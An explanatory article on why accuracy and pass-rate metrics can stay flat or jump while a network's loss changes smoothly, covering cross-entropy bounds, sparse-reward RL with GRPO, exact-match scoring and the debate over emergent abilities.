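# How accuracy metrics can hide continuous changes in loss during neural network training

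## How loss and accuracy are computed from a network's outputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. In classification, the network takes an input such as a photograph and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A language model does much the same when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from its vocabulary. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to slightly improve the outputs on some set of examples.

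Engineers usually track training with two numbers, loss and accuracy. Loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answers, and it changes a little at nearly every step. Accuracy is the fraction of examples the network gets right. Both are computed from the same outputs, but loss can fall for thousands of steps while accuracy stays the same, and accuracy can then change a lot when loss changes only a little. Much of the explanation is arithmetic, as an example with three classes shows.

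### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number for each class. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines these raw scores, before any normalization, as the logits. A logit can be negative or very large, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

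p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k, p_k is its probability and K is the number of classes. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

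Suppose a network outputs logits (2, 1, 0) for three classes, and class 2 is the correct one. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

### From probabilities to a loss, and to a right or wrong answer

To compute the loss, one first writes the correct answer as a one-hot target, a list with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 everywhere else. In the example that is (0, 1, 0). Cross-entropy multiplies the logarithm of each predicted probability by the matching entry of the target, adds up the products and flips the sign. The zeros in the target wipe out every term but one. As *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) points out, what remains depends only on the probability of the correct class:

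loss = −ln p_y, where y is the correct class

The loss for the example is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. A probability of 1 on the correct class would give a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 would give 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss of a dataset is the mean loss over its examples.

Accuracy is computed from the same three logits, but it depends only on whether the network's answer is correct. That answer is the argmax, the class with the highest score. Here it is class 1, which is wrong, so the example counts as 0. A correct answer would count as 1. Accuracy is the mean of these zeros and ones, so on a set of 1,000 examples it can change only in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

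The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Accuracy on a single example is 1 if the margin is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the second class is correct, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts exact ties as errors, while *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) applies a fixed tie-breaking rule. Exact ties are rare in practice, so the choice seldom matters.

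Many benchmarks measure the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ, a general form given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026). Accuracy is the case where Z is the margin and τ is zero.

Now let training raise the second logit and leave the other two alone.

| Logits | Probabilities | Margin | Loss | Brier score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −1.0 | 1.41 | 1.02 | class 1, wrong |
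| (2, 1.9, 0) | 0.490, 0.444, 0.066 | −0.1 | 0.81 | 0.55 | class 1, wrong |
| (2, 2.1, 0) | 0.446, 0.493, 0.060 | +0.1 | 0.71 | 0.46 | class 2, right |

Raising the second logit from 1 to 1.9 cuts the loss by 0.59, but accuracy on this example stays at 0. Raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 cuts the loss by only 0.11, yet accuracy goes from 0 to 1. Accuracy changes when the second logit passes 2, where the loss is 0.76. The loss falls smoothly through that point.

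The Brier score in the table is another continuous measure. It comes from meteorology, where *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a long dispute over what scale to use for rating weather forecasts. In the form used here, it is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot target. For logits (2, 1, 0), that is 0.665² + (0.245 − 1)² + 0.090² = 1.02. Unlike cross-entropy, the score depends on how the network spreads probability among the wrong classes, and it cannot exceed 2. Cross-entropy has no upper limit unless it is modified. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) limits it to ln(1/p_min) by setting a minimum of p_min for every probability.

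### Chance level, and which examples the numbers come from

A loss of 1.41 is hard to interpret on its own, so it is usually compared with the chance level, the score of a model that has learned nothing. A model that gives each of K classes the same probability has a loss of ln K on every example, and random guessing among K equally common classes is right 1/K of the time. For three classes, that is a loss of 1.10 and an accuracy of 33%; for ten classes, 2.30 and 10%. If some classes are more common than others, the chance-level accuracy is higher, because a model can always answer with the most common class and be right as often as that class appears in the data.

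New networks tend to start with a loss near the chance value, so programmers check the initial loss to catch bugs. In CS231n's *Softmax exercise*, from a Stanford course on computer vision, students build a ten-class classifier with tiny random weights and compute its loss before training. The result is 2.326, close to the chance value of −ln 0.1 = 2.303.

In the three-class example, the wrong answer at logits (2, 1.9, 0) has a loss of 0.81, below the chance value of 1.10. The network has learned something about this example, but its accuracy here is still zero.

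Loss and accuracy also depend on which examples are averaged. The same exercise splits its data into 49,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the training examples only. The other examples are held-out data, used to check whether what the network has learned carries over to inputs it was not trained on. A training run therefore has at least four curves, since loss and accuracy can each be measured on the training data and on the held-out data. A statement like "accuracy jumped at step 10,000" is incomplete unless it specifies which data was used.

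### Why training uses the loss

Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, can't train on accuracy directly because it needs an objective with a slope. For each weight, it computes how much the objective would change if that weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that improves the objective.

Accuracy has no useful gradient with respect to the weights. Every margin is a continuous function of the weights, so if no training example is exactly tied, a small enough change to the weights leaves the sign of every margin the same. The network's answers and its accuracy then stay the same too, so the gradient of accuracy is zero. At the exceptional settings of the weights where an example is tied, accuracy can jump, and where it does, the gradient does not exist. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* states that the zero-one loss, which is 1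 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is piecewise constant in the weights over the training set, and that its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

Without a gradient, the remaining option is to try many settings of the weights and keep the best. In *Machine Learning*, a lecture note for a graduate course at New York University, Cho (2025) calls this blackbox optimization and describes it as notoriously difficult. It is impractical as a general method for networks with millions or billions of weights. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), minimizing the zero-one loss is NP-hard even for simple linear rules, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

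The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is p_k minus the target for class k. For logits (2, 1, 0) with class 2 correct, the three derivatives are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. The loss therefore falls if the second logit rises or either of the others falls, and changing the second logit has the largest effect. Raising it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0075 but leaves accuracy at 0. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes the same contrast for two classes, noting that the loss falls smoothly as predictions get closer to correct, even before an example crosses the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

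Cross-entropy is one of several continuous substitutes for accuracy, called surrogate losses. The perceptron loss, which Cho traces to the 1950s, equals the size of the margin when the answer is wrong and zero when it is right. The hinge loss is similar but stays positive until the margin reaches a set value. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at a finite margin, so it keeps changing with the margin even when the answer is right.

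The parameters that minimize a loss such as cross-entropy may not maximize accuracy. *EXACT* (2022) describes a toy problem for a linear two-class classifier in which the global minimum of cross-entropy yields 60% accuracy, although other parameters reach 80%. Minimizing hinge loss also gives 60%.

Le and colleagues prove that only one kind of loss gives the model with more errors the higher loss for every dataset and every pair of models. It is the zero-one loss multiplied by a positive constant, with an optional offset that depends on the label. Such a loss is flat wherever accuracy is flat, so its gradient there is zero. Any loss with a slope that gradient descent can use must therefore, for some dataset and some pair of models, fail to give the model with more errors the higher loss.

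### What one loss value implies about one answer

Loss and accuracy are still related. The network's answer on a single example must be right if the loss is low enough and wrong if it is high enough.

When a network classifies an example incorrectly, some other class has a logit at least as high as the correct class's, and so a probability at least as high. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half. The loss on that example is therefore at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693, for any number of classes.

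When the network classifies an example correctly, the correct class has the highest of the K probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the highest is above 1/K unless they are all equal, which a positive margin rules out. So the loss is below ln K.

Both bounds follow from one inequality. The loss is equal to ln(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(z_k − z_y) over the wrong classes. With m for the margin, the largest term in S is exp(−m), and none of the K − 1 terms exceeds it. Hence:

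ln(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m))

By the inequality, the loss is at least ln 2 when the margin m is zero or less, and below ln K when m is positive. For logits (2, 1, 0) with the second class correct, m = −1, so the inequality puts the loss between 1.31 and 1.86. The actual loss is 1.41.

With two classes the left and right sides are the same. The loss is then a function of the margin alone, and the cut is exact: below 0.693 the answer is right, and at 0.693 or above it is wrong (counting a tie as an error). With more classes a gap opens up. For ten, any loss between 0.693 and 2.303 can belong to a right or a wrong answer. Le and colleagues show that neither bound can be improved, and their constructions are easy to try with numbers:

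- Give the correct class a logit of 0.1 and the nine others a logit of 0. The correct class has a probability of only 0.109, but every other class has 0.099. The answer is right, with a loss of 2.21.
- Give the correct class a logit of 0, one rival 0.1 and the other eight −10. The correct class now has a probability of 0.475 and the rival 0.525. The answer is wrong, with a loss of 0.74.

The incorrect prediction has a third of the loss of the correct one. The two cases differ in how the remaining probability is distributed. A low probability can still be the highest if the other nine classes each have a small share, but not if one of them has a large share. Cross-entropy with a one-hot target doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the probability of the correct class.

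Because of the same effect, answers do not all become right at the same loss. In the three-class example, the answer changed at a loss of 0.76 with the third logit at 0. It would change at a loss close to ln 2 (about 0.69) if the third logit were far below the other two, and close to ln 3 (about 1.10) if it were just under 2.

The ambiguous range widens as classes are added, from 0.41 for three classes to 1.61 for ten. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln K is 10.8, so almost any single-token loss above 0.693 seen in practice can occur whether the model's top choice is right or wrong.

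Enaieh and Fercoq (2026), in *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks*, use the lower bound to show that training accuracy is 100% if the loss on every training example is below ln 2. A mean loss below ln 2 does not guarantee this, because many very low losses can offset a few high ones. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that, for K classes, a network that classifies every training example correctly can have any mean cross-entropy between 0 and ln K. In one of their tasks, addition modulo 31, which has 31 classes, a network with perfect training accuracy could have a mean loss anywhere up to 3.43.

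## Why accuracy can stay at zero while the model improves

Suppose a language model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and each city name is one token. Early in training, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.01 and Sydney 0.02, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. Training then moves nearly all the probability to these two cities, but Sydney stays slightly more likely than Canberra.

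| Canberra | Sydney | Loss | Margin | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.20 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 1 |

If every question in a test set follows this pattern, the mean loss drops from 4.61 to 0.80 while accuracy stays at 0%. A further drop of 0.02 takes accuracy to 100%. Most of the early progress came from lowering the probability of irrelevant tokens, which never changed which token ranked first.

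Accuracy can stay at zero only while the mean loss is at least 0.693, because no wrong answer has a loss below that value.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that a metric with any cut-off jumps when the underlying score crosses it, however small the steps in which the score rises. The height of the jump therefore does not indicate how fast the model was changing.

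### How the spread of margins shapes the rise

The margins of real test questions don't all rise above zero at the same point in training. In a simple model, the margins across the test set are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Accuracy is the share of margins above zero, which is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the s = 1 column below, m/s equals the mean margin.

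| Mean margin m | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | under 0.001% | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| −2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 3 | over 99.999% | 99.87% | 93.3% |

Suppose training raises the mean margin by 1 every thousand steps. Accuracy goes from 2.3% to 97.7% as the mean margin rises by 4s. This takes 2,000 steps if the questions are similar (s = 0.5) and 8,000 steps if they are varied (s = 2). Over that range, the accuracy curve is four times as steep on average for the similar questions, even though the mean margin rises at the same rate in both cases.

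The loss falls fastest at very negative margins, where accuracy is nearly flat. With two classes, an example's loss falls by 0.92 as its margin goes from −3 to −2, and by 0.62 as it goes from −1 to 0. In the s = 1 column, accuracy gains only 2 points over the first interval and 34 over the second.

The normal distribution is an assumption that a test set can easily violate. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, accuracy can rise in two steps with a plateau between them. The spread can also change during training. Looking at the margins themselves is safer. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) defines the margin error as the share of examples whose margin is no more than a threshold γ. At γ = 0, this is the ordinary error rate. At γ = −2, it is the share of examples that are still far from correct, which can fall while accuracy stays at zero.

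Even this would miss most of the progress on the Canberra question, where the margin was never below −0.69.

### Zero correct answers in a small test

Measured accuracy can also be zero because the test has too few questions. If the model's true accuracy is a, the chance that it answers all n independent questions wrong is (1 − a)^n. For a true accuracy of 0.1% and 100 questions, that is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If true accuracy improved tenfold from 0.01% to 0.1%, the measured accuracy on such a test would usually stay at zero.

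A model that scores zero on 100 questions could still have a true accuracy of almost 3%. The usual 95% upper limit is the accuracy at which a score of zero would occur only 5% of the time, and solving (1 − a)^100 = 0.05 gives a = 2.95%. For n questions, the limit is roughly 3/n. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, a score of zero with one attempt per problem therefore rules out only accuracies above about 1.8%.

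Adding more questions solves this problem but not the earlier one. At m/s = −3 the true accuracy is 0.13%, so measured accuracy on 100 questions will be zero about 87% of the time, while 10,000 questions will produce around 13 correct answers. But accuracy would still be zero on a million questions like the Canberra one, where a wrong answer is slightly more probable than the correct one.

That last result depends on how the model picks its answer. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. When the correct token has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong token has 0.46, greedy decoding is wrong every time, but sampling is right 45% of the time. For a one-token answer, sampled accuracy equals the probability of the correct token, so it rises smoothly from 1% to 45% as the loss falls. It has no cut-off at a margin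 of zero, though it can still be measured as zero if too few samples are drawn.

### Measuring very small pass rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The method keeps sampling answers to a question until r of them pass, then records r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. If r is 1 and the first success comes on the 4,000th try, the score is 0.025%. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped sampling at 100,000 samples on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

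The score r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate of the pass rate, but it is biased. For r = 1 and a true pass rate p, its average over many repetitions is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is about seven times the true rate when p is 0.1%. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased when r is at least 2.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of language models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mix of code and other text. They expected that if the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, the pass rate should be exp(−c·N^(−α)), with c and α fitted to the task. They fitted this formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the largest model's pass rate. For the hardest questions, where small models rarely passed, they also used the loss on the reference answer.

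| Task | Actual pass rate | Predicted | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, code models | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed models | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed models | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

Emoji Movie, in which the model has to name a film from a row of emojis, is a standard example of an emergent ability, one that seems to appear suddenly as models grow. At a pass rate of 0.261%, a model that tried each of the test's 41 questions once would score zero about 90% of the time. PassUntil detected steady improvement on this task, all of it in a range that an ordinary test reports as zero.

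Pass rates also began to rise at very different model sizes for different questions. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate went from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. On another, it was zero up to 0.2 billion parameters and only 0.8% at 1.5 billion, so an average over the two mostly reflects the easier problem.

Even when measured with PassUntil, five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting dates in an invented format, improved faster with model size than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. The other three tasks had no successes in some small models even after 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues prove that multi-step reasoning, a popular explanation for emergence, would have the opposite effect, because if each step follows the formula, the whole chain improves more slowly than the formula predicts.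 They suggest that a model contains several circuits (groups of weights that carry out one computation) for the same task, and that a better one becomes dominant as models grow. Their evidence is a good curve fit on 20 questions per task, and they call their own validation superficial.

Accuracy on Emoji Movie looked flat at zero because the measurement was too coarse, while the five accelerating tasks remain hard to predict even with fine measurement. These comparisons are between models of different sizes, but the same sampling works on successive checkpoints of one training run. Longer answers also keep accuracy low because every token has to be right, as in the arithmetic tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.

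### Zero floors and chance floors

PassUntil needs tasks where guessing almost never works. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 Emoji Movie questions because some film titles are common words, such as "it", which models of any size produce by accident.

A model that can answer 1% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 1% on free-form questions, and 300 questions would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. On four-option multiple choice, the same model would score 25.75%. It would take about 13,000 questions for the difference between that score and the 25% expected from pure guessing to reach two standard errors.

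The two floors also hide different things. At a chance floor, accuracy still responds to the margins, but noise makes the changes hard to detect. In the normal model, 25% corresponds to m/s = −0.67, where accuracy is close to its most responsive. Accuracy does miss any progress that raises the probabilities of all the options equally. For example, a model may first learn that the answer should be one of the letters A to D. The probability of the correct letter then rises from, say, 0.0001 to 0.25, and the loss falls from 9.21 to 1.39, while accuracy stays at 25%.

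On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model can score well below the 25% expected from chance if the wrong options include a tempting mistake. A rise back to 25% may then be real progress.

### When the pass-or-fail test is the training signal

In all the cases so far, the zero was only in the measurement. Training followed the loss, so the weights kept changing.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on pass-or-fail rewards is different. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. In the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), training then compares the answers within the group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a common training library, gives the formula for an answer's advantage, the number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

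advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With one success in a group of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With no successes, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *BV-Blend* (2026) includes the short proof, which also covers groups where everything passes. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the result is zero rather than undefined.)

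*VeriGate* (2026) notes that, at a pass rate p, a group of size G has a p^G + (1 − p)^G chance of providing no reward gradient. For groups of eight, that chance is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 10% and 99.2% at 0.1%. The expected gradient also shrinks at low pass rates. A derivation in *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that it contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.03 at 0.1%.

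Some setups penalize drift from the original model, and this penalty can change the weights even when all the rewards are zero. VeriGate warns that such updates can undo learning on hard problems. In Hugging Face's trainer the penalty is off by default, so the model learns nothing from a batch in which every answer fails.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward was exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was beyond the model, so every group of attempts failed and the gradient was zero throughout. Training for longer would not have helped.

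Algorithms designed for sparse rewards may not help either. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths in star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at the start, and its success rate stayed at zero with all four methods they tried, a plain one related to GRPO and three meant for sparse rewards. On a smaller graph, where it started with about 20% success, the model learned the task with all four.

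Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, worked. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check only two branches before answering, which fails on the hard graphs. The average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model was solving only the easy half. A single curve of average reward would have hidden the zero reward on the hard graphs.

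### Telling a slow start from a stalled run

Some runs with almost no reward later succeed. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used programming puzzles in an invented language that their 4-billion-parameter model could not solve in 128 attempts. Training made no progress when they rewarded only full passes. They then rewarded the fraction of test cases each program passed, which gave even bad programs different scores. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with full passes still below 0.01%. They then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, starting from a checkpoint of this warm-up. The pass rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

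Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term that more often describes a late rise in test accuracy after a network has fitted its training data. Here the training reward was flat too, but a pass rate under 1% is not the same as zero. Each step used 768 attempts (16 at each of 48 problems), so even a pass rate of 0.1% would produce about three successes every four steps. On a plot from 0 to 100%, that would look the same as no successes at all.

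Learning on easier problems can also help a model with harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that reward on longer tasks can stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. While reward is near zero, updates from shorter tasks keep improving the internal features that the model needs for longer ones.

In RL training, the loss is also zero if every group fails and there is no penalty term. Checking the loss, the obvious remedy in ordinary training, therefore doesn't always show whether the model is improving, so practitioners use other checks.

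Verma first suspects the code and settings around the model. In an early run on an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so none could pass. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off only about 3%, and the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. A faulty program for extracting answers can also keep accuracy at zero when the model is often right.

The next check is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal, which Hugging Face's trainer logs as `frac_reward_zero_std`. Verma recommends counting all-wrong and all-right groups separately, since all-wrong groups call for easier problems and all-right groups for harder ones. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for RL on diffusion models, treats a value that stays above 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen difficulty.

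I would not stop a run based only on a high share of failed groups. Verma nearly did so with a 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition mathematics, where about 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss. The model seemed to have stopped learning, but the remaining steps had a mean reward of 0.48, and it was learning from them. A high share of failed groups means slow learning, and the model learns nothing from the reward only if every group fails on every step.

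Sampling many more answers per problem can distinguish a tiny pass rate from a true zero. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At a pass rate of 0.1%, pass@1 is 0.1% but pass@1024 is 64%. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports both measures during the training of a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing, so a large k is useful when the pass rate is near zero but much less useful later in training.

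A graded score, such as the fraction of test cases passed, can also show changes below the passing threshold, but a model can raise this score without getting closer to a full pass. Verma trained a search agent with a reward for word overlap with the correct answer. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They controlled how often the training games showed the switch, then ran RL and recorded which runs learned it. Nearly every run learned to switch either for all nine tested rules or for none.

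The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, computed before RL began, predicted whether a run would learn the switch. If each attempt has probability p of switching and winning, a group of N attempts adds 1 − (1 − p)^N to this number. Across 400 runs, an expected number of about 10 gave a 10% chance of learning the switch, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. At p = 0.1% and N = 16, each group adds 0.016, so reaching 35 takes about 2,200 groups.

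The count also explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 succeeded with groups of 256. Larger groups mean fewer groups, and a second success in the same group adds little.

When the switch was rarest, none of 90 runs learned it. The familiar tool still won most games, so RL kept reinforcing it and cut the small probability the model gave to switching by between a quarter and a half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then raised the budget four- and eightfold at one of those levels of rarity. The count predicted 15.1 successes in 20 runs, and 15 runs succeeded. The threshold of 35 was measured in this puzzle world, with models of at most 85 million parameters, and it changed with the learning rate and the optimizer. One would have to measure it again for a large language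 model.

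## Answers scored as all right or all wrong

Many language-model benchmarks use exact match, which gives a score of 1 if every token of the output equals the target and 0 otherwise. For example, an answer to a sum with one wrong digit scores 0. A model can therefore get better at predicting every token for a long time before it often gets a whole answer right.

Suppose the correct answer has L tokens, and a model that has got the earlier tokens right gets the next one right with probability p. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with p³, and the whole answer with

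probability of an exact match = p^L

The loss on each token is −ln p, so the same quantity can be written exp(−L × loss).

| Probability per token | Loss per token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 0.1% | effectively 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

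For a ten-token answer, raising p, the probability the model gives each correct token, from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss per token by 0.59 and raises accuracy from 0.1% to 35%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss by less than 0.1 but raises accuracy to 90%. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is p^L, which has slope L × p^(L−1). For ten tokens, the slope is 0.02 at p = 0.5 and 9.1 at p = 0.99, while for one token it is 1 at every p.

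The quantity p^L rises smoothly, without the cut-off that accuracy has under greedy decoding, but the early part of the rise is too flat to see on an ordinary plot.

When a model samples its output, the probability that it produces the target is the product of the target tokens' probabilities, which need not be equal. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding losses, so this product is exp(−total loss on the target). Hu and colleagues point out that this can understate the chance of a correct answer, because several outputs may be acceptable and the same text can come from different tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can build "123" from one, two or three tokens. With greedy decoding, all L margins must be positive, so a single wrong token is enough to keep the answer wrong.

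In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect record falls to s, which is ln s / ln p. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. The loss per step differs by only 0.009, so a loss curve that seems to have flattened out can hide a tenfold gain in the length of task a model can finish.

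### The argument that emergent abilities are a mirage

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters. They suspected that scoring long answers by exact match could make small, accumulating gains look like emergence, but they thought this was an incomplete explanation at best.

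Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it. They plotted all their curves against model size, not training steps. The formula p^L also applies to successive checkpoints of one run, since it uses only the model's current probabilities, but their experiments did not measure how p changes during training.

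Like Hu and colleagues, they assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The chance p of getting one token right is then exp(−loss). For an answer of L tokens, the chance of an exact match is exp(−L × loss), and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p). The results below are for a ten-token answer with c = 1 billion and α = −0.5, values chosen only to give round numbers.

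| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right | Wrong tokens out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 4.2% | 2.7 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 73% | 0.3 |

The last two columns score the same outputs. Growing the model from 1 to 10 billion parameters removes more than half the errors but raises exact match by only 4 points. The next tenfold increase removes fewer errors but raises exact match by 33 points.

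Under this model, ten-token accuracy at 100 billion parameters is 37%, the same as one-token accuracy at 1 billion. On the usual plot, with model size on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right by a factor of L^(1/|α|), here 100, without changing its shape. Exact match is steeper than per-token accuracy over the range of sizes that researchers happen to test because the shift brings the flat early part of the curve into that range.

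*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* derives the same kind of shift for answers with several fields that must all be correct. In its test of current language models, the exact score on a multi-field task stayed near zero for every system but one, while a graded score rose smoothly. A single system above the threshold is weak evidence for the size of the shift, though the result fits the general pattern.

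Schaeffer and colleagues add that apparent jumps can come from using too few test questions or testing too few large models. With few large models, a steep but continuous rise can look like a leap between two neighbouring points.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy followed the familiar pattern of staying flat and then rising sharply as model size increased.

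Schaeffer and colleagues then kept the outputs and changed the score to token edit distance. This is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. If each digit is a token and the correct sum is 8230, then 8130 has a distance of 1 and 8199 a distance of 3, while exact match gives both a zero. On this score, performance improved smoothly with model size. The distance also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the target, as L × (1 − p) predicts. (The true distance is somewhat larger, because missing and surplus tokens count too.)

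*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also returns to exact match, with more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer. I find this more convincing than the switch to edit distance because it keeps the disputed metric and still shows gradual improvement where the published curves were flat.

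However, the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one, so a smooth line through only four model sizes cannot rule out a sudden change between those two.

### Which metrics show jumps on BIG-Bench

If jumps come from the scoring, they should cluster on particular metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes, calculated as the square root of the median squared difference. The score is negative if performance falls. Results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 score 4, while results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 score 39.

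Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities annotated by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper. The abilities on that list appeared under only 4 metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is ordinary accuracy over the listed options, together accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

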